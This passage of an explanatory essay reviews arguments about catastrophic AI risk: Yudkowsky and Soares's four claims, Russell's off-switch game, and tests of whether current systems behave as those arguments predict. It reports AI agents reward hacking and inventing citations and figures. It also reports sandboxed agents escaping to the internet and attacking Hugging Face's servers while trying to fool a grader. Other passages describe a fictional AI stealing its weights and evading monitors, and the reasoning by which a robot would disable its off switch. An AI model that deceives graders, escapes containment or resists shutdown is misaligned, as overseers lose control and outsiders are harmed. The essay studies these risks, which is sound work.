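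Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. Hanson thought that intelligence depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, so no single insight would unlock the rest. Because research teams copy and buy one another's advances, he expected growth to spread through the whole economy, even if it became very fast by historical standards, and did not expect one project to pull far ahead of everyone else. Even *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on the case for a sudden takeoff, concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, though it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases.

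Events have so far favoured Hanson on this point. Several companies have models of similar ability, and rivals tend to match an advance within months. Yudkowsky can reply that radiation from the Chicago reactor also rose and levelled off all morning before the chain reaction became self-sustaining.

### AI research by AI in 2026

The loop that Good imagined has begun to form, though people are still part of it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours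 on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

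These figures show that AI is doing much more of the work, but they do not measure k. Even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research, k could still be below 1 if each advance made the next one harder to find. A short doubling time doesn't show that k is above 1 either, because companies keep adding chips and money. Like Fermi's pulls on the control rod, these additions push the curve upwards whether or not the process could sustain itself. To estimate k, someone would have to hold the chips, money and staff constant and see whether progress levelled off. Progress can also accelerate dramatically while k stays below 1. When k rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the total number of improvements rises from 10 to 100.

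### Why a smarter machine might not be a kinder one

Two further ideas connect a mistaken goal to human extinction. Bostrom (2012) named both in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means.

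Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with a story about intelligent birds, which they continue in *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement. The birds evolved to feel that a nest is correct when it holds a prime number of stones, so thirteen seems right to them and nine seems wrong. A human visitor could fully understand this and predict which nests the birds would admire, yet feel no urge to rearrange the stones. In the same way, a superintelligence could understand human morality without being moved by it. One objection is that a machine would have to learn any complex goal, and that learning a goal may involve reasoning about which goals make sense. A machine that reasoned well might then end up with better goals than the thesis suggests.

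The thesis is also weaker than it can sound. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, on a website that Yudkowsky helped to found, is only about which AI designs are possible. Some of them want only to make paperclips, and others are nice. The thesis does not predict which ones people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that readers easily slide from the claim that few combinations of intelligence and motive are impossible to the much stronger claim that all are about equally likely. The argument that AI will kill everyone needs something closer to the stronger claim, which orthogonality alone does not establish.

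Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reasons to survive, gain resources and resist interference. Suppose a machine wants as many prime-numbered nests as possible. If someone switches it off, it will build no more nests, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire land, stones and computers, and it could use human bodies too. In Yudkowsky's best-known phrase, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky says he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder, because the result would be bad by the goals he has now. For much the same reason, the machine would not want anyone to change its goal. People could switch it off, change its goal or compete for its materials, so it has reasons to deprive them of power even if it bears them no ill will.

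These reasons are stronger for some goals than for others. A machine that only wanted to put thirteen stones in a nest, and could finish in a few hours, would gain little from conquering the world. Most people find money useful whatever they want, yet few try to take over a country. The argument is strongest for an agent that pursues an open-ended goal over a long time and has little else to lose.

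### What the book changed

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bases its case on four linked claims: people can build superintelligence, it will be misaligned, it will overpower us, and we will not get a second try.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for Lawfare, lists the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for the first claim. No law of physics requires machines to stay less intelligent than brains. Some AI companies openly plan to build superintelligence and would profit from it, and AI that automates AI research could get them there sooner. Yudkowsky had made the physical point in 2006. Signals in the brain travel at no more than about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and he argued that a computer could in principle run a human-like mind a million times faster, completing a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Critics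 of the book mostly accept the first claim. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, describes people who dismiss superintelligence as too distant to worry about as complacent.

The second claim, misalignment, has changed the most. Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AI is "grown, not crafted", because training sets the billions of numbers inside a model, its weights, without anyone designing them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis. Engineers can read the finished weights, much as biologists can read DNA, but cannot tell from them how the model will behave.

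On this account, training also gives a model something like wants. A chess program defends its queen because programs that do so win more games, and it makes sense to describe it as wanting to win, whether or not it feels anything. Companies now train agents to complete long tasks despite obstacles, which rewards persistence in the same way. But training selects for behaviour and shapes the motives behind it only indirectly. Evolution selected our ancestors for eating energy-rich food and gave them a taste for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be helpful to have some equally odd taste and, once it has the power, to satisfy it in ways that have nothing to do with helping anyone.

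In *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, the magazine she edits, Collier finds this argument suspicious because Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. She argues that if AI is bound to turn out alien whether it is crafted or grown, the way people build it can't be the reason.

This is only partly fair to the earlier chapter. The tank detector and the smile detector were both trained networks, and Yudkowsky warned even then that researchers might assemble a working AI without understanding it. He thought this was a bad way to build one and compared it to alchemy. He hoped that builders would understand their designs well enough to prove things about them, as engineers did for computer chips with 155 million transistors. The book claims that every leading company has instead chosen to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky's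 conclusion is the same as before, but the remedy he once hoped for is no longer available, which explains much of his greater pessimism.

Collier's stronger objection is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, and that when they have behaved badly their motives have not looked alien. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people talking. One of the book's examples of strangeness is "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 flew into a jealous rage at a journalist after it failed to break up his marriage. Jealousy is a familiar human emotion, and developers have since made open hostility of that kind very rare. Collier agrees that their methods may not work on far more capable systems, but she objects that the book cites the failures of current AI as evidence while setting aside its successes.

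The comparison with evolution has problems too. Kraus points out that nobody was in charge of evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes. Our distant ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward, while a language model learns the concept of helpfulness from its training text. Training may still attach the model's motives to the wrong concept, since engineers can reward only what they observe. But these differences make evolution a doubtful guide to how far the model's motives will end up from the ones engineers intended.

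*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* states the core of the argument without analogy. Developers train AI on tasks they can easily grade, in situations where it can do no great harm, and nobody can predict what it will do when it is far more powerful and has far more options. The essay considers this a reason for concern, but a much weaker one than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, also complain that the book offers too little evidence for so extreme a conclusion. Both criticisms are reasonable. Our inability to predict what such an AI will do is a reason for real fear, but it does not by itself support a confident prediction that everyone will die. To reach that prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals would leave room for people, which depends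 again on how close training comes to its target.

### Would it win?

If a superintelligence wanted humanity out of the way, Yudkowsky and Soares think the conflict would be like a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They admit that they can't say how the machine would win, but they think the outcome is predictable, just as anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them without knowing its moves. In 2006, Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he knows where they will end up.

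The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. It steals its own weights, secretly runs a copy of itself, causes a pandemic, becomes a true superintelligence and eventually spreads through space. A real AI would at first need people to act for it, and might pay, trick or blackmail them. According to AI Frontiers, a language model with an account on X asked its followers for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

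The reviewer at Understanding AI finds this third claim the weakest, arguing that a small advantage in intelligence can decide a chess game because the players see the whole board and start with equal forces. A rogue AI would start with almost nothing, against governments and companies that already own nearly everything. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were cleverer than Franklin Roosevelt, and they built him an atomic bomb without acquiring any political power. The reviewer also sees a tension between the book's claim that some systems are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict how they will turn out and its guess that a superintelligence could "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week. Living things and societies may be too complex to master by thought alone, so even a superintelligence might have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. Collier had the same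 doubt. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she reported that the biologists she had asked were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do such work without many rounds of tests.

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in their online supplement. They say a superintelligence would run simulations, extract far more from existing data than people do, allow wide margins for error in its designs, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2006 that if a human civilisation were locked in a box and could act on the outside world only through extremely slow mechanical arms, it would put all its ingenuity into building faster ones. Kraus accepts that the speed-ups could be very large but doubts that they would make the more exotic inventions easy, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. Nobody has data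 that would settle this. The need for experiments is a reason to expect delay more than safety, since an AI could wait for the results.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also has a weakness, because the physicists were a small group who mostly shared their government's aims and couldn't copy themselves. People are also giving AI agents money, accounts and control of computers because doing so is useful, which would reduce a rogue AI's initial disadvantage.

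Another objection is that people would have AI on their side. A person can draw with a chess program by running a second copy and playing the moves it suggests. The reviewer at Understanding AI thinks humans could likewise defend themselves with rival systems nearly as capable as the rogue one. Kraus adds that cheap models could watch more powerful ones for signs of malice, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would have blocked several of Sable's steps. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep any of these systems loyal, so the systems might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the second. The defence fails if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about misalignment, but it is a good one if training works fairly well on most systems, even if alignment isn't perfect.

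### Only one try

Yudkowsky made the fourth claim before the book, in *AGI Ruin*, a list of his reasons for despair, where he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Soares compare the task to building space probes, whose defects may show up only after launch, to running nuclear reactors, where events can outpace the operators, and to computer security, where an intelligent adversary looks for any weakness. They say superintelligence would present all these difficulties at once.

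Collier argues that this works only if progress is sudden. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, people can learn from each generation how to handle the next, and so get more than one try. She was surprised that fast takeoff, a rapid leap from below human ability to far above it, got only two sentences, in the introduction. The subject was once central to Yudkowsky's thinking. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, described their institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff.

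Max Harms defended Yudkowsky in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable does not improve itself much until humanity has already lost, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for more than one attempt at deflecting it. Everything engineers have learned about spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, he argues, an AI that tries to take over the world and fails may teach people something, but it will not give them experience with an AI that can succeed.

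Collier conceded in reply that she had been wrong to say the book's argument depended on the most extreme version of the explosion. She still thought the book's certainty required a sharp break somewhere. She accepted that a misaligned AI capable of taking over the world could, by definition, do so. But she argued that AI might be better than human experts at many things for a long time without being able to defeat everyone, and that a lot would depend on what people did in that period.

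Harms is right that there can be only one first encounter with an AI able to overpower us, but as Collier points out, that doesn't settle how well earlier encounters would prepare people for it. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one commenter argues that the differences in conditions may not matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

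In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the makers of an AI called Sable keep it in check with monitoring and other "clever tricks", which stop working when it begins to reason in concepts its monitors were not trained on. They say an alarm that goes off at thoughts about gods throwing lightning would miss the same thoughts in terms of electricity and air pressure. Collier replies that calling the safeguards shallow and the machine's abilities deep assumes the conclusion. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone.

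Kraus thinks the best reason for hope may be that people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the safety problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. The second reply is more serious, because people can check a mathematical proof step by step but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a superintelligence will stay friendly. Still, it seems too strong to say that no AI could be both useful for this research and safe enough to use.

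Kraus also complains that the people in Sable's world are oblivious to the danger. By the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules for AI. When people did prove the hypothesis with AI, in November 2026, companies were testing their models, European law covered the most capable ones, and politicians were publicly arguing about the risks. The story seems wrong on this detail, but that doesn't show that the tests or laws would stop a real Sable.

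Collier says she would agree with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high. She objects to the certainty in the title, which requires all four claims to hold and every proposed safeguard to fail.

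## Why does Russell think the usual way of building AI is unsafe?

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues against an assumption that his own textbook had taught since 1994. The textbook describes an AI system as something that tries to score as well as possible on a measure of performance. For example, a route planner should find the shortest path, and a chess program should win. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell said he had missed the flaw at the time, which is that nobody can fit everything that matters into one measure.

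Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People give the machine a fixed objective and it works out how to achieve it. According to his book, as quoted by AI and Faith, this works if the objective is "complete and correct" or if people can easily reset the machine. A powerful system operating in the wider world meets neither condition. A chess program meets both, and a robot that can only roll around a laboratory comes close, because its makers can foresee most of what it might do.

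Russell compares the designers of such a system to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly that, so his food, drink and family turned to gold.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains why it is dangerous to give an AI an objective that leaves things out, as Midas's wish did. If the objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables.

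Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this claim. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on the same limited resources. If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower a missing attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one in the objective, and score higher.

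Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers can measure only revenue and engagement, so they tell the machine to maximise those two. If it shifts resources evenly, the total at first rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5, so an early check would show an improvement. But revenue and engagement can still rise, so the machine continues until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

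This result holds only under certain conditions. A machine has no reason to change an omitted attribute if leaving it alone doesn't hinder its objective, and a machine that stops at "good enough" may never reach the extremes. The loss is unlimited only if the omitted attribute can fall very far and gains elsewhere can't make up for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can, at least in theory, keep benefiting if they revise the objective as they see the results. But this works only while the machine lets them revise it, and instrumental convergence gives a machine with a fixed objective a reason to prevent that.

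### Do recommendation systems prove the point?

Russell's main real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which companies typically set to maximise clicks or viewing time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that these algorithms learn to change people as well as learning what they like, because it is easier to find things that people will click on when their tastes are more predictable. He adds that this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

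The best evidence that feeds change opinions is an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions. The shifts were small, about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations according to PsyPost (2026), but many people have spent years on such feeds. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with.

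An earlier study with Meta, during the 2020 American election, found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The X experiment suggests this is because turning off an algorithm doesn't reverse the effects of turning it on. The University of St.Gallen reports that users kept following the accounts they had found through X's algorithm after it was off.

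This supports Russell's general point, since a system built to hold people's attention affected something that presumably wasn't part of its objective. It does not support his more striking claim, because the researchers measured opinions and engagement, and a shift in opinion doesn't show that anyone became more predictable. X's algorithm also favoured conservative posts and political activists, which it could do just by showing people what gets a reaction. To learn the strategy Russell describes, an algorithm would have to optimise for clicks over the long run and learn that changing its users brings in more of them. The source he cites for this is a magazine article he co-wrote.

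### Machines that do not know what people want

Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including choices, commands, requests and even inaction. "Preferences" here covers everything people care about in how the future might go, so the machine can't treat the last instruction it received as all that they want.

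Russell and his colleagues expressed these principles mathematically as "assistance games". A person and a machine play a game in which both receive the same score, but only the person knows how the scoring works. The machine starts with several guesses about the scoring, each with a probability, and revises them as it watches what the person does. The person knows this and may act partly to teach the machine.

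Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot with the fixed goal of taking the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire and the mother barricades the door, but the robot still tries to take them there. A robot playing an assistance game would take the barricade as evidence that she doesn't want the children to go.

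### The off-switch game

Russell likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would still resist being switched off.

The robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot does not know which. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The average values, writing E for an average over the robot's guesses, are therefore:

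- acting at once: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring to the person: E[max(U, 0)]

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by deferring because the person stops the action in the one case in five where it would lose 20.

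Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the person errs more often than that, a robot that cares only about the person's interests should ignore the switch. Sometimes this is the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

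A single error rate is a simplification. In the paper's model, people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold. People can also err because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the machine know different things, so even a perfectly sensible person may press the switch at the wrong moment.

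The robot's incentive to defer also depends on it staying unsure. The values stay at +10 and −20 in every row below, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

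Once the robot is certain, it learns nothing from the person's decision. It therefore gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and it loses by deferring to anyone who might be wrong. Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently very uncertain, because it would then have no idea which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

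### When the machine stops asking

The off-switch game assumes that the robot can learn about U only by seeing whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this the main objection to Russell's approach.

Suppose the robot in the worked example could disable its switch and study the person until it knew for certain whether the action was good. It would then act only in the good cases, which is worth 8, minus any value lost to studying. Deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.8, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch if that loss is less than 1.2. This does no harm if the robot reaches the right conclusion, but if its method of inferring preferences is flawed, it will settle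 on the wrong objective and nobody will be able to stop it. It may also resist correction long before then, because it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to proceed alone.

In comments published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that a machine could become sure of a terrible objective only if its designers had initially given the true one a probability of zero. He said that with a broader range of starting guesses, it would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. Even if it settled on a slightly wrong objective that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects too little benefit from further evidence to justify gathering it, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule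 people now know how to write down would leave the machine far from human values.

Yudkowsky is right on one point, that a machine's uncertainty does not protect people if its learning rule is bad, which is when they would most need the off switch. Russell also assumes what he needs to show when he uses the 99.9% figure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that an almost complete objective can still have terrible results if the one thing missing competes with everything else. Still, a machine that asks before acting gives people a chance to find the flaw while it is learning, and a machine with a fixed objective has no such learning period.

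### Whose preferences, and when?

Other objections concern the preferences themselves. One is that people often act against their own preferences. If a machine assumed that people always do what is best for them and watched someone lose at chess, it would infer that the person wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, it needs a good account of how people make mistakes.

People also want incompatible things. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, lists several unsolved questions, including how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's and what to do about people who want others to suffer. Preferences also change, so a machine built in 2022 must weigh what its owner wants then against what the same person will want in 2035. Worse, it might gradually alter people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as Russell accuses recommendation systems of doing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,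 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe machine must also allow for cases where a person has no ranking between two options.

Russell mostly replies that these are research problems. That is partly fair, since any powerful machine that serves many people will face them, and a fixed objective would settle them only by default. But the problem of changing preferences threatens his proposal more directly than the others do. His first principle is that the machine should satisfy human preferences, and unless designers specify more than that, it could do so by changing what people prefer.

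### Language models are not built this way

The most practical objection is that the AI industry has taken a different approach. After a language model has learned from text, developers usually refine it with human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. This process doesn't require the model to be uncertain about what its user wants.

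Russell regards that as a reason to change the process. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called the training of language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). In Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026), he described the resulting models as imitators of human beings. He told ERR that chatbots flatter people because training has taught them to please, and that a system that was never quite sure of its objective could avoid this.

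*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, makes the same criticism in more detail. Human feedback rewards whatever impresses the people giving it, so it can reward deception. It also discourages a model from asking questions, because people judge one answer at a time.

They then tried assistance games on a much larger scale than anyone had before. In the video game Minecraft, a player built a house from a plan that the assistant could not see. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans were possible, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. A standard learning algorithm failed because most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers had more success when they separated guessing the plan from deciding how to act on that guess. With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's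 actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When the new assistant had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This weakens the complaint that assistance games are too hard to compute outside toy problems. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), however, note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that perfect play remains intractable in general, and they find an exact solution only for a special class of games. The Minecraft result is less reassuring about safety, because a Minecraft house has an exact plan and the researchers could score it block by block. The assistant was therefore never at risk of learning from a badly designed measure of what people value.

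Some of the approach carries over to language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model list its guesses about what a user wanted, imagine the answers to a possible question, and ask it only if the expected improvement was worth the user's trouble. This is close to the calculation in the off-switch game. On household planning tasks, their method satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as the researchers increased their reasoning effort, so more thinking did not by itself make them more deferential. However, the user in these tests was another language model, and the method is applied to a finished model and doesn't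 change how developers train it.

### Where Russell and Yudkowsky part

Russell and Yudkowsky both fear a capable machine with the wrong objective, but they disagree about where that objective comes from. In Russell's account, people specify the objective and get it wrong. Yudkowsky now thinks the problem is worse, because training gives a machine goals that nobody chose. If he is right, developers can't simply build in Russell's three principles, because they don't know how to reliably give a machine any objective.

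In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Russell answered that this applies only to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that future systems might combine it with parts that people can program. In 2022 he predicted that AI would move back towards such designs within a decade. So far, companies have instead put ever more money into language models. He told ERR in 2026 that the older approach might still prove right, and that universities should keep working on it while industry pursues one idea.

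According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell also said in October that he regretted using the word "alignment" in 2014. He said it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. Tests had shown that a model OpenAI planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, and the company had just scrapped it. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

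Russell is therefore more hopeful than Yudkowsky about finding a technical remedy, but he does not think a remedy would be enough. Someone would still have to make every developer use it, because a malicious one, the "next Dr. Evil" in his words, could leave the safeguards out. He points out that governments have failed to do anything comparable about malicious software.

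## Do today's AI systems behave as the accident arguments predict?

Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about where a machine's bad objective would come from, but both arguments lead to predictions that researchers can test on existing systems. If the arguments are right, some systems would learn to satisfy only a measure of success when training rewards that measure instead of what people wanted. A system pursuing a goal would also act against people or rules that stand in its way. And a system that behaved well in the situations its training covered might behave differently elsewhere, because training can reward behaviour only in those situations.

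If capable AI systems never behaved as the accident argument predicts, the argument would be much weaker, though finding such behaviour would not prove that AI will kill everyone.

Much of the evidence comes from the reasoning that many language models write out before they act, known as a chain of thought. When investigators report that an agent believed or decided something, they are mostly relying on this text. It is useful, but it may leave out what drove the behaviour.

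### Cheating on the task

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a program by feeding inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. The agent gained access to the hidden copy and submitted it as its own work. The grader rewarded the exact match, which made the model more likely to do similar things again.

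In another case, an OpenAI agent had to name lakes larger than 5 million square metres and cite a web page. It had the right answer but no citation, so it posted the answer online and cited its own post, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026). Another agent couldn't find earnings figures for a Californian county, so it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source.

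Agents also pick up cheating from one another. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plans in advance. In the basic set-up, an agent received a programming problem and several tests for its code, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed that test. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work.

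Vaid traced the difference to a single line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the visible tests decided whether their code was accepted. When single agents received the same line, 30 out of 68 cheated. In other experiments, 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

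The agents may have been trying to work out what the person setting the task would accept, since the extra sentence suggests that the tests matter most. But Russell worries mainly about wishes that people forget to include in the objective. Here the instructions included the wish, and a hint about scoring was often enough to make the agents act against it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case so far began in July 2026 during a routine test of two OpenAI models' hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran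 the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with no direct internet access.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but on 8 July one of them started a message board on a service they all shared. Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another.

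Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they expected an automated grader to read the record of each run and fail them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

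The agents thought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, might hold useful information about the grader. After gaining access to the internet, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the check that the agents were trying to defeat did not exist. OpenAI had not set up its grader to look at how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

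Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses AI to sort real warnings from false alarms, and cut the agents off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents, but the company did not know whose they were. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it with the break-in the next day and went public on 21 July.

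The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), they also reached internal credentials and five customer datasets that seemed to be related to the test. OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used credentials for four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. It reported the attack to the police and had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but it could recover from the damage.

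### Why the agents did it

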